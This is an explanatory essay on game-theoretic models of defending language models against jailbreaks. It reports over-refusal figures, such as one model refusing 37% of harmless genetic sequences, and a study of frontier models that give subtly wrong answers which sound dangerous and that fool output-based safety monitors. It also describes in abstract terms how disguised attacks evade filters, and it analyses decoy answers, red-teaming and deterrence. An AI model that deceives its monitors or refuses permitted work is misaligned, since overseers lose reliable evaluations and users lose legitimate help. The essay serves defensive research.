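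The transfer matrix can't represent either column exactly, because it adds together the protection from separate defences. Half a unit on each of ten skills therefore gives every pair a detection rate of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so five units appear to cover all the pairs. But two independent detectors that each work half the time would miss a quarter of the attacks. The sum is right only if the two never catch the same attempt, so the matrix can overstate the combined effect of partial defences.

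Recognising one component of an attack is enough to block it when honest users hardly ever use that component. A reader who writes to a crossword chatbot in a homemade cipher is probably trying to misuse it, and the newspaper can refuse without decoding the message. But honest readers may well use poems and metaphors, since people who like crosswords also like wordplay. To refuse only the harmful poems, the filter has to identify what each poem is about and interpret any metaphors in it.

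A filter can avoid part of this work by checking the reply for the forbidden answer, such as "lighthouse" or an unmistakable description of one, regardless of how the request was worded. One such filter works against every disguise that leaves the answer readable, so its *G* can be very large. It fails against disguises that also change the answer, unless it can use the prompt to decode the reply, as the joint filter of Cunningham and colleagues tries to do.

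### False alarms on harmless requests

Suppose the newspaper receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attempts to cheat. It installs ten skill detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, independently of the others. Together they flag about 9.6% of honest requests, so if the newspaper refuses every flagged request, it turns away roughly 950 honest ones a day to stop at most 100 attempts to cheat. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues reached with their final system, the filter would flag about five requests a day.

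Their cascade of two filters shows one way to use crude detectors without this drawback. In an earlier version, the first filter could flag about 10% of all traffic because it didn't refuse any requests itself. A poem detector could serve as the first filter. The second filter would then have to understand the poem, so the cascade saves computing power but doesn't solve the harder problem of recognition.

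False alarms can be much more common when a harmless request concerns a dangerous subject. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, reports how often language models refused to screen genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either kind. A refusal is some evidence of danger, but a laboratory could hardly work with a screener that, like Sonnet 5, refuses more than a third of harmless sequences.

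The game of Wu and colleagues represents these losses only indirectly, through the budget. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) includes them directly in the defender's payoff. In its game, the defender faces either an attacker or an honest user and can't tell which. The honest user's behaviour follows a known random pattern. The attacker gains from the attack but is penalised if caught. The defender gains from catching attackers and loses from each false alarm. In equilibrium, the attacker essentially copies the honest pattern, but uses only the kinds of behaviour that bring the highest reward.

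This makes defence by component less effective. If readers know that the newspaper blocks ciphers, they will switch to poems, which it can't reasonably block. The skills that remain in use will tend to be those that honest people also use, and for these the filter has to detect the whole disguise.

### When more disguise stops paying

Heavy disguise can also hurt the attacker by making the answer less useful. In their more realistic game, Wu and colleagues multiply the attacker's payoff by a usefulness factor *g*(*k*), which never rises with the number of skills *k* and approaches zero as *k* grows. The attacker's payoff can't exceed *g*(*k*), so it also approaches zero, and the best number of skills is finite.

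Take one intent, ten skills, a budget of 5 and no transfer. If every added skill preserves 80% of the answer's usefulness, the attacker's expected payoff is

$$0.8^k\left(1-\frac{5}{\binom{10}{k}}\right)$$

The best choice depends on how much usefulness survives each skill:

| Skills per attack | 50% survives | 80% survives | 95% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
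| 3 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When 80% of usefulness survives each skill, attackers do best with two skills, because a third loses more in usefulness than it gains in stealth. The best number is one at 50% and three at 95%. A larger defender budget can also lead attackers to disguise more heavily. If the defender has 20 units, the best choice at 80% is three skills, with a payoff of 0.43.

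Each of these figures is for a defender who knows how many skills the attacker will use and spends the whole budget on combinations of that size. If attackers can choose the number after seeing the defence, the defender has to divide the budget. At 80% and a budget of 5, the best division puts about half on single skills and half on pairs, so that both give the attacker the same payoff. That payoff is 0.60 instead of 0.57. The defender can leave triples unguarded, because even an undetected triple has a payoff of only 0.51.

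Wu and colleagues infer from their result that defenders can concentrate on moderately complex attacks. But the theorem doesn't determine how complex that is, and they let usefulness fall arbitrarily slowly. If attackers have only ten skills, the best number to combine is finite anyway, because no attack can use more than ten. Wu and colleagues also assume that the defender's clues about intent stay the same or weaken as attackers add skills. Weaker clues could make heavier disguise more attractive, but none of their proofs uses this assumption.

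Measurements suggest that the loss of usefulness is real but shrinking. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss and defined it as the share of a model's original usefulness that disappears when an attack succeeds. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 28 attacks on Claude models, using harmless biology questions and keeping the best score from ten ways of asking under each attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

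The study doesn't count the skills in each attack. If each attack used two, these averages would mean that about 82% of usefulness survives each skill on the weaker model and 96% on the stronger one. The last two columns of the table differ in roughly the same way, so better models may make it worthwhile for attackers to combine more skills.

Zhu and colleagues also found that attacks which added more text to the request tended to reduce usefulness more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Usefulness also fell more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions that mainly tested recall. Both results fit the assumption that usefulness falls with complexity. In a preliminary test on a task for AI agents, usefulness still fell by 40% on average for a variant of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, so disguising requests may still greatly reduce usefulness on long tasks.

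But how much an attack degrades the model's answers doesn't depend on complexity alone. Some elaborate ciphers got past Anthropic's filter more than half the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third. An attack found by automated search evaded the filter in 92–100% of cases and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Versions that were better at evading the filter did not make the answers any worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on an attack's disguise to degrade the model's answers.

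### Diminishing returns to the budget

Wu and colleagues also prove that larger budgets bring what they describe as diminishing returns. The proof relies on averaging defence plans. For example, averaging the best plan for a budget of 10 with the best plan for a budget of 30 gives a plan that costs 20 and provides at least the average of their coverage. The best plan for a budget of 20 must do at least as well, so the curve of coverage against budget never bends upwards.

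The proof gives each cell of the table a fixed weight, whereas an attacker who plays a best response moves to whichever cell is weakest. It then derives diminishing returns in the attacker's success from the fact that success falls as coverage rises, but success can fall without diminishing returns. The conclusion still holds, because when a defender averages two tables, the weakest cell in each row is at least as strong as the average of that row's weakest cells in the two original tables.

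"Diminishing" here means only that returns never increase, so they can stay constant for a long time. In the crossword game with single skills and no transfer, they fall only twice before coverage is complete, each time when the defender moves on to the next intent.

Wu and colleagues suggest that their result explains the "safety plateaus" seen in practice, where further spending hardly improves safety. The model can't produce a true plateau above zero, because every combination responds at least somewhat to direct effort. A large enough budget therefore stops all attacks, and a curve with non-increasing returns can't go flat before it reaches zero. Progress can still become very slow if the remaining intents are rare or *N* is large. A real plateau would need some other cause, such as attackers who learn new skills as fast as the budget grows, or a limit on how many honest users the developer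 is willing to turn away.

The result also applies only to changes in budget, with the transfer matrix held fixed. Making each unit of effort protect against more combinations can help far more than adding another unit. With ten units and no transfer, the newspaper lets through 89% of attempts that use pairs of skills. If each unit also gives half protection against every pair that shares a skill, the same ten units cover the two most likely intents completely, and only 20% of attempts succeed.

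## Misleading the attacker about weak points

Better transfer lets each unit of effort cover more combinations. Wu and colleagues also propose a defence that needs far less coverage, which is to persuade attackers to use the combinations that the defender is ready for. They call it provably optimal, and in their model it removes the advantage attackers get from having many combinations. But it depends on attackers believing what they see.

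### The value when the deception works

Attackers find weak points by probing, so a defender can tamper with the results. For each intent, the defender picks one combination as a decoy. When a disguised request uses that combination, the defence detects it but appears to accept it, and returns a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker mistakes the decoy for the weakest combination for that intent and uses it for the real attack. If the newspaper can make metaphor plus poem look like the surest way to get a single crossword answer, readers who want one will use that pair, and the other 44 pairs no longer need guarding.

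Only one cell per intent now matters. A unit of budget spent on the decoy for intent *i* stops a share $p_i$ of all attempts, where a unit spread along the whole row stopped only $p_i/N$. Once the defence detects every attack at one decoy, the next unit goes to the decoy for the next likeliest intent. Number the intents from the likeliest down and let *m* be *c* rounded down. For budgets below the number of intents *M*, the attacker's success is

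$$V_M=1-\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j-(c-m)\,p_{m+1}$$

and from *M* upwards it is zero. The number of combinations has dropped out. With a budget of 2, readers succeed 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 20% of the time, whether they use single skills, pairs or triples. Against pairs, the honest defence left them at 97.8%.

This is the formula for larger budgets in the original game, with *c* in place of *c*/*N*. Successful deception therefore has the same effect as multiplying the budget by *N*. Against 45 pairs, two units spent on decoys are as effective as 90 units spent without deception. Against 4,950 pairs, they are as effective as 9,900.

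Transfer lowers this exchange rate, so deception adds least where defences carry over well. If a unit of effort gives at most full protection against any one combination, deception multiplies the budget by κ, the effort needed to cover a row, instead of by *N*. For example, when work on each pair of skills half-protects every pair that shares a skill with it, the factor is 5 instead of 45.

### What "optimal" covers

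The optimality proof covers how to divide the budget among intents once the attacker has been deceived. Without deception, spreading the budget along one row catches a share *c*/*N* of the most likely intent. A deceiving defender could choose to catch the same share at a decoy, so the best use of decoys does at least as well. This argument is correct, but it assumes that the deception succeeds, which is the hard part. The proof also doesn't compare deception with better transfer, or account for the drawbacks of maintaining the deception and giving false answers to honest users.

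The result is also not an equilibrium in the sense of the original game, because a reader who learned of the plan would change strategy. With both units on decoys, the other 44 pairs are unprotected, so an informed reader always gets through. A reader without inside information can use the even mix from the original game, ignoring every signal and picking one of the 45 pairs at random, and succeed at least 97.8% of the time however the newspaper uses its two units. The newspaper therefore gains from deception only when readers make mistakes.

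It is also unclear how the defender would create the false impression. A decoy can't look weaker than an unprotected combination, and this plan leaves every other combination unprotected. A reader who probes all 45 pairs for a single answer will find that all 45 seem to work, and 44 of them do. To make the decoy stand out, the newspaper would have to make the other pairs look guarded, but it can't selectively refuse requests that it fails to recognise. It could refuse requests at random, which would hurt honest readers, or publish false claims about its filters. A real model's trained refusals would make some combinations look strong anyway, which leaves some room for decoys, but in the theorem, the defender can choose what the attacker believes.

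The experiments skip this step too. Wu and colleagues forced their attack program to use the combinations that had held up best during probing, and its scores fell by 35 to 71 per cent. These drops estimate how much deception would help the defender if it worked. In the 2025 version, they call the drops a lower bound because a real defender could strengthen the decoys further, but that applies only to attackers who are deceived.

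### When some attackers see through it

Let β be the share of attackers who go to the decoy, and suppose the rest know where the real gaps are. A unit on a decoy then stops β$p_i$ of all attempts, which is more than it would stop if spread along the row once β exceeds 1/*N*. For pairs, the decoy only has to fool more than one attacker in 45.

This doesn't mean the defender can keep up. If 90% of readers fall for the decoys, three units stop all of those readers, and the overall success rate drops to 10%. To reduce it to 5%, the newspaper has to protect the real table by covering the other 44 pairs for the most likely intent, which brings the total to 47 units. Without deception, it would need about 124. But with 4,950 pairs, the total rises to 4,952, so the required budget again grows in proportion to *N*. The budget doesn't depend on the number of combinations only if the share of attackers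 who see through the deception is no larger than the success rate the defender will tolerate.

### Attackers who expect to be deceived

Economists and security researchers study this problem with signalling games. The sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver sees only the message, updates their beliefs and acts. In network security the usual example is the honeypot, a computer that looks ordinary but exists to attract and observe intruders.

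Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, model a defender who knows which machines are honeypots and decides how to describe each one. The attacker sees the description and either attacks or withdraws. Write *v* for the attacker's gain from breaking into a normal machine, *a* for the cost of any attack, and *o* for the extra cost of attacking a honeypot. If the defender describes every machine the same way, the description is uninformative, and the attacker has only the overall share of honeypots, *h*, to go on. Attacking pays when (1 − *h*)*v* − *ho* − *a* is positive, that is, when

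$$h<\frac{v-a}{v+o}$$

With invented values of 10 for the gain, 1 for the attack and 2 for the extra cost of hitting a honeypot, the threshold is a honeypot share of 75%. A rational attacker stays away above that share and attacks every machine below it. An attacker who attacks every machine hits honeypots as often as their share predicts, so its expectations can be wrong about a particular machine but are right on average.

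So deception can still help against an attacker who reasons about it, though its value now comes from wasted attacks and deterrence. Deterrence works poorly for chatbots because another prompt costs almost nothing. If an attempt costs a thousandth of what success is worth and a fake answer adds no further cost, 99.9% of apparent successes would have to be fake before attackers gave up. In the game of Wu and colleagues, attempts cost nothing, so no share below 100% would deter attackers.

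A defender can try to raise those costs by banning accounts, which raises *o*, or by wasting attackers' time, which raises *a*. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) wastes attackers' time by using several AI agents to draw a suspected attacker into a long, misleading conversation. Li, Lin and colleagues report that this significantly increased the time and computing power needed for a successful attack, even when the attacker had adapted to the defence.

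Attackers may also notice clues that something is a trap. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that Pawlick and Zhu found that the ability to detect honeypots always helps the attacker and, surprisingly, sometimes helps the defender too. Their payoffs suggest this could happen if honeypots are so common that attackers stay away and the defender learns nothing from them. An imperfect detector may bring attackers back, and some will attack honeypots that it missed. Both sides can gain only because the defender values the information, so this can't happen in a zero-sum game like that of Wu and colleagues.

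The remaining possibility is that many attackers don't reason this far. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and models both naive and fully rational players. In some of the main cases, the rational players exploit the naive ones without being fooled themselves. For a chatbot, β therefore has to be measured, and it probably differs a good deal between a bored teenager, an automated script and a well-funded group.

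### Checking the answer

Even a naive attacker may later discover that an answer is fake. If the chatbot answers "watchtower" when the solution is "lighthouse", the word has the right number of letters, but the crossing clues will soon show that it is wrong. The reader then tries another pair and succeeds, because both units were spent on decoys. The 20% success rate therefore holds only if nobody tries again. Fakes should last longest where checking is slow or expensive, as with instructions that can be tested only in a laboratory.

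The attack program of Wu and colleagues would have been easy to fool, because during probing it measured only how often the model refused. But they used another language model to score how useful the final answers were, and an attacker could add the same check to the probing stage.

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) suggests how well such a check would work. It compared genuinely harmful answers with fakes written to look harmful but be useless in practice. A group of standard automated judges could barely tell them apart, flagging 93.3% of the real answers and 90.6% of the fakes. A stronger judge, told to watch for vague or misleading answers, rated 78.2% of the real answers and 36.1% of the fakes as usable. Human raters gave the real answers an average usability score of 3.38 out of 4 and the fakes 1.50. If half of all apparent successes were fake, an answer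 that passed the stronger judge would be real about 68% of the time, which would help an attacker but leave considerable doubt.

Simko and colleagues then trained models to prefer the fakes to real harmful answers, while still treating both as undesirable. Attacks that still got past the trained models generally produced less usable answers. The training did not consistently help against an attacker who optimised directly for usable content rather than a judge's approval.

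Automated attacks that rely on a weak judge are the easiest to mislead. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that replaces a model's refusals with fake successes, often strings of symbols that supposedly encode the instructions. The attack program's own judge scores the fake as a success, so the search ends. Against four such programs, this cut attack success by an average of 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the fakes 4.52 out of 5 for compliance. But the programs ran with their original settings and had not been adapted to handle fakes, and a person who tried to decode the symbols would find no instructions. The most persistent program still succeeded 74–80% of the time against three of the six models on one benchmark.

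The fake answers of Zhao and colleagues stop attackers from trying again. They don't steer attackers towards a guarded combination, so the defender doesn't have to make every other combination look strong. With a detection rate of 90% and ten independent attempts, an attacker who gets honest refusals succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. One who believes the first fake and stops succeeds only 10% of the time. This could be a large practical gain, but it requires a filter that already recognises most attacks.

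### False answers to honest users

Wu and colleagues think their method is practical partly because a fake answer could pass for a hallucination, the kind of confident error that language models already make. An attacker would struggle to tell the two apart, but so would an honest user whom the filter has mistaken for an attacker. A refusal at least lets that user know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

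Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness. Their system steps in only after a refusal, and scores on an instruction-following test were identical with and without it. But that test checks things like word counts and formatting, which give a model little reason to refuse, so it can't measure what happens to people whose harmless requests the model wrongly turns down.

For the newspaper, suppose that 100 readers a day try to cheat, each with up to ten attempts, and that the filter detects 90% of attempts. Convincing fakes would reduce the number who succeed from about 65 to 10. If the filter flagged honest requests as rarely as the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, about five honest readers a day would get false answers, which many editors would accept for a crossword. With the ten crude skill detectors, about 950 would. The stakes are higher in a laboratory. If Claude Sonnet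 5 had returned fakes instead of refusals in the *BioFirewall* tests, it would have given invented results for 37 of 100 harmless genetic sequences.

A cautious developer might use fakes only when the filter is nearly certain and refuse openly otherwise, but attackers could then learn from the refusals again. The fakes also need to look valuable to an attacker without giving anyone dangerous information they could use directly, and *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) scores each decoy on both. These aims can conflict. Simko and colleagues found signs that the most effective fakes for training were those that stayed fairly close to real harmful answers, rather than the most useless ones.

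Fake answers can mislead the developer too. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some frontier models already respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong. The researchers found no apparent cause for this behavior. The answers fooled every output-based monitor tested, which makes safety benchmark scores unreliable. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations did detect them. A developer can run such a classifier on its own model, and so can an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model.

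## Finding and repairing weaknesses before they are used

In the games described so far, the defender sets up the defence once and the attacker then responds to it. Real developers keep testing their systems and repairing the weaknesses they find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when continual testing and repair covers every attack, and when it makes attacking a waste of effort. The answers depend less on the size of a fixed budget than on how quickly each side finds weaknesses and how quickly the defender repairs them.

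### Three conditions for covering every attack

In one model, there is a fixed list of *N* attacks, such as the 45 pairs of skills that a reader could use to get a single crossword answer. In each round, testers try some of the attacks and report any that work, and developers then update the defence. An attack is open as long as it works. Language models answer partly at random, so "works" may mean that the attack succeeds more often than a chosen threshold.

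Majumdar and Chavan prove that the number of open attacks eventually reaches zero under three conditions. In each round, testing must have some minimum chance *f* of finding each open attack. Every reported attack must stop working by the next round. Later updates must never reopen an attack.

The proof follows one attack at a time. An open attack survives a round with probability at most 1 − *f*, and once repaired it stays repaired, so the chance that it is still open after *t* rounds is at most $(1-f)^t$. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks is open can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

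$$P(\text{some attack is still open after } t \text{ rounds})\ \le\ N(1-f)^t$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as *t* grows. Summing it over all rounds, with each term capped at 1, bounds the average time to full coverage, which is at most *N*/*f* rounds. After ln(20*N*)/*f* rounds, full coverage is at least 95% likely. The argument works even if some attacks are easier to find than others and testers change their methods as they learn.

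If the newspaper tests one random pair per round, *f* is 1/45, and about 307 rounds give 95% confidence. The actual average is about 198 rounds. The simple bound of *N*/*f* is 2,025 rounds, which is far too cautious here.

*N* appears only inside a logarithm in the 95% formula, so increasing the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950 raises the required time by only 69% if *f* stays the same. But keeping *f* the same takes 110 times as many tests per round. If the newspaper still tests one pair per round, it needs about 57,000 rounds, 186 times as many as before.

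The chance of finding an attack can fall from round to round, but the chances must add up to infinity for testers to be sure of finding it eventually. If the chances in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, an attack is still open after *t* rounds with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so testers eventually find it. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, testers never find half of the attacks. An organisation can count automated tests, human testers and reports of real incidents towards the total, though an incident report arrives only after someone has done harm.

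The condition that updates never reopen an attack may be the hardest to meet. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a model's earlier safety training. Suppose each round of testing has a 10% chance of finding and repairing each open attack, and each repaired attack has a 1% chance per round of reopening. The share of attacks that are open then settles at about 9% rather than falling to zero. To guard against reopened attacks, Majumdar and Chavan wrote a program that checks each new version of a filter against a growing list of attacks it must block and harmless prompts it must allow. This can show that the filter still handles everything on the list, but not that it handles paraphrases.

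### A list that keeps growing

Attackers also learn new skills, and developers give models new abilities that make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of models that can read longer texts at once, which lets an attacker fill a prompt with demonstrations of the forbidden behaviour.

When the list keeps growing, the defence can eventually stop each attack without ever stopping all of them at once. Suppose readers invent one new disguise each day and the newspaper blocks it the next day. Some disguise then works every day, even though none works for longer than a day. The theorem for growing lists guarantees only that each particular attack will eventually stop working, provided testing keeps a minimum chance of finding it.

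When attacks combine skills, the number of open attacks can grow without limit. Suppose attackers learn one new skill per round and use skills in pairs, so that the 101st skill adds 100 new pairs. If testing finds each open pair with a 10% chance per round, a pair stays open for about ten rounds on average. By the time attackers have 100 skills, about 900 of the 4,950 pairs are open. With 200 skills, about 1,900 of 19,900 are open. An attacker who picks blindly does worse because the open share has fallen from 18% to under 10%, but one who knows where the gaps are has about twice as many to choose from. Keeping the 10% chance also requires the defender to increase the number of tests as fast as the number of pairs grows.

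### Repairs that cover a family

A repair often stops more than the attack testers reported. Majumdar and Chavan model this by grouping attacks into families, which they call patch regions. In the transfer matrix, work on any attack in a family protects fully against the others.

Suppose attackers have 30 skills, which make 435 pairs, and each round tests one pair at random. When *j* pairs are still open, the next find takes 435/*j* rounds on average. Adding up these waits gives

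$$435\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{435}\right)\approx 2{,}894\ \text{rounds}$$

The first half of the pairs takes only about 300 of these rounds, while the last pair alone takes 435. If the pairs instead fall into 29 separate families of 15, the same calculation gives about 115 rounds. Each repair then covers 15 times as many pairs, but the work finishes 25 times faster because there is no long search for the last few. If a repair works only half the time and failed repairs do no damage, the time doubles to about 230 rounds.

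How the families overlap can matter more than their size. Suppose each family consists of all pairs that contain a given skill, so that every pair belongs to two families and finding it repairs both. The first repair now covers 57 pairs instead of 15, yet full coverage takes about 589 rounds. This is because the repairs eventually leave a single open pair, which random testing takes 435 rounds on average to find. When families don't overlap, an unrepaired family always has all 15 pairs open, so it is easier to find. Testers who tried each pair once from a list would finish in 435 rounds even if each find repaired only that pair, so part of the delay comes from testing at random.

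Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, built a defence that in effect forms families by similarity of wording. They model a conversation as a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a reply in each round and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. Because nobody can work through every possible conversation, they look for local stability. Blocking a prompt gives only "fragile" safety if many similar prompts would work, and the defence is stable once nearly all of those fail too. Their program simulates an attacker's search, stores every prompt that worked in reality or simulation, and blocks new prompts that are very similar. Against the stronger of two automated attackers, it cut the average number of successes in 200 rounds on the model DeepSeek-V3 from 79 to 39. In 100-round tests on four models, the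 reductions ranged from about 20% to 62%. The 39 remaining successes show that the defence was still some way from stability. The small number of blocks during an attack reveals little about how often the defence would refuse harmless requests, though Han and Zhu take it as a sign that ordinary users would hardly notice. A new combination of skills can also express the same intent in quite different words, which would probably put it outside every family the program already blocks.

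### Making attacks not worth the effort

The defender may not have to cover every attack if attackers give up first. The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's work is a Stackelberg game in which both sides search for a single weakness. Suppose the weakness is a disguise that makes the crossword chatbot give away the day's solution. The newspaper first commits to a discovery rate *m*, which is how fast it finds weaknesses by testing, and a repair rate μ, which is how fast it notices and fixes one that a reader is already using. The reader sees both rates and chooses a search effort *x*, at a cost of $c_A$ per unit.

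The reader finds the weakness at rate *rx*, where *r* is the productivity of the search, and so wins the race with probability *rx*/(*rx* + *m*). A winner can use the disguise for 1/μ days on average, and gains *v* per day. The reader's expected payoff is

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{rx}{rx+m}-c_A\,x$$

The first bit of effort brings in *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit, and each further bit brings in less. If even the first bit doesn't pay for itself, the reader won't search at all. The newspaper therefore deters the reader when

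$$m\mu\ \ge\ \theta=\frac{v\,r}{c_A}$$

The threshold θ is high when success is valuable, searching is productive or effort is a small burden. Because the two rates multiply, a newspaper that doubles its repair rate can halve its discovery rate and still deter the reader.

Below the threshold, the reader's best response and resulting chance of success are

$$x^*=\frac1r\left(\sqrt{\frac{\theta m}{\mu}}-m\right),\qquad p^*=1-\sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}}$$

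In Majumdar and Chavan's starting case, *m*, μ and *r* are all 1 and θ is 4, so the attacker's search effort is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Lowering the discovery rate from 1 to 0.25 reduces the effort to 0.75 but raises the chance of success to 75%. Better discovery can therefore make attackers try harder but succeed less often, so a rise in attempts doesn't prove that a defence is getting worse.

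### What deterrence costs

Let $u_m$ and $u_\mu$ be the costs of raising the discovery and repair rates by one unit, and let $m_0$ and $\mu_0$ be the rates that the newspaper already has. If deterrence requires raising both, the cheapest way costs

$$2\sqrt{u_m\,u_\mu\,\theta}\;-\;u_m m_0\;-\;u_\mu\mu_0$$

The first term is the cost of building both capacities from nothing, and the cheapest plan splits it equally between discovery and repair. The other two terms are the credit for existing capacity. If one capacity is much more expensive than the other, the newspaper raises only the cheaper one.

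Full deterrence isn't always the cheapest plan. Suppose a unit of discovery costs 1.5, a unit of repair costs 2, and the newspaper loses 8 for each day a reader can use the weakness. Without new investment, its expected loss is 4. Full deterrence would cost about 3.43. The best plan raises the discovery rate only to 1.089 and the repair rate to 1.633. Readers then succeed a third of the time, and spending and losses total about 3.03.

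Depending on unit costs, the best plan may be to invest in nothing, in discovery only, in repair only, in both while attacks continue, or in full deterrence. With the other values as above, full deterrence is best if a unit of discovery costs at most 1 or a unit of repair costs at most 0.25. Investing in nothing is best if a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair costs at least 6. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and did not fit them to data on attacks, so these numbers can't show whether a real company should aim for deterrence.

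### When attacks become cheaper

In their second experiment, Majumdar and Chavan set the unit costs of discovery and repair at 0.6 and 1.2 and vary the attacker's search cost. Their formulas give these results:

| Search cost | θ | Cost of full deterrence | Spending plus losses under the best plan | Attacker's success under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0% |
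| 0.5 | 8 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4.99 | 3.71 | 58% |
| 0.125 | 32 | 7.80 | 4.10 | 73% |

When the search cost is 4, the defender's existing capacity is enough to deter the attacker. Below 0.6, deterrence is no longer worth the investment. At 0.125, the defender does best to keep discovery at its current level and invest in repair. Attacks then usually succeed, but the attacker has less time to profit from them. At this search cost, allowing investment in repair cuts the defender's total from 6.57 to 4.10.

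The cost of deterrence, before subtracting the value of existing capacity, depends on the product of θ and the two unit costs. If attacks become ten times cheaper, θ rises tenfold, so the product of the unit costs must fall tenfold to keep this cost the same, for example by each falling 68%. The net cost would still rise somewhat, because existing capacity is worth less when new capacity is cheaper.

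By the same formula, a technology that lowers every cost for both sides helps the defender. Suppose AI halves the attacker's search cost and both of the defender's unit costs. θ doubles, but the product of the unit costs falls to a quarter, so the first term shrinks by about 29%. If AI halves the cost of discovery for both sides but doesn't change the cost of repair, the first term stays the same.

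This advantage comes from fast repair, the second way to deter attackers, which works only if they gain more the longer a weakness stays open. An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer needs only one success. If that success is worth a fixed amount *W*, the defender has to find weaknesses at a rate of at least *Wr*/$c_A$, however fast it repairs them. If attacks then cost a tenth as much, the defender has to find weaknesses ten times as fast, instead of raising its discovery and repair rates about threefold each.

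The number of combinations doesn't appear in this game, because both sides are looking for the same single weakness. With many open combinations, each unit of search would presumably be more likely to find one, which would raise *r*, and θ with it.

### When both sides invest more

An older model asks what happens when attacker and defender both increase their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, consider a system with *N* unknown flaws, for which the two sides search independently. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold

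$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws that still work. Suppose there are 45 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10, the attacker has about 7.8 usable flaws. The number peaks at about 11 when each side finds half of them, falls to 4.4 when each finds 40, and reaches zero when the defender has found them all. Investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

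Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army attacking a thinly held border can mass its troops at a weak point, but a defender with enough troops can hold the whole line. They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. The defence must win wherever it is at full strength, and enough investment must bring it to full strength everywhere. Some lower level of investment must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit, and a breakthrough at any one point must be enough for the whole attack to succeed.

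The second condition may not hold when attacks combine skills. If both sides' efforts grow in proportion to the number of skills, the number of pairs grows faster than their efforts do. With ten skills there are 45 pairs, and if each side finds ten of them, the attacker can use about 7.8 of the ten it finds. With 100 skills there are 4,950 pairs, and if each side finds 100, the attacker can use about 98. Both sides have invested ten times as much, but they are further from the point where more investment starts to help the defender. Repairs that cover whole families would bring that point closer.

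Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves doubt that missile defence can meet the second condition. To shield a ship completely, the defender would have to surround it with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Short of that, some interceptors will miss. If they hit 90% of the time and the defender fires one at each missile, then on average one missile gets through when the attacker fires 10, and ten get through when the attacker fires 100. A filter that lets through a small share of attempts, however much the developer spends on it, fails the first condition instead, with a similar effect. When attempts become cheaper, attackers can make more of them, and more will succeed even if the filter checks every one.

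Their flaw model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would decisively favour defence only if defenders found most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* leaves open how plentiful flaws are and how easily AI will find the subtler ones. A 2026 LessWrong post, *vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, offers a guess, arguing that people have so far searched only a small part of the world's software, which favours attackers, and that AI now makes a thorough search possible. The post's author estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, together with earlier tools,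 found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. At that rate, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that 20–30% of the flaws an attacker finds independently would still be usable. The post's author expects defenders to win in the long run but predicts a rough transition, partly because publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

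In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) object that the model barely covers companies that don't invest. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that neglect was often a reasonable gamble because attacks needed skilled people and vulnerable companies far outnumbered attackers. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, these companies relied on a low θ instead of a high discovery or repair rate. Cheap AI labour raises θ, which removes this protection even if the companies' own systems don't change. Murphy and Stone also point out that real systems keep changing, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

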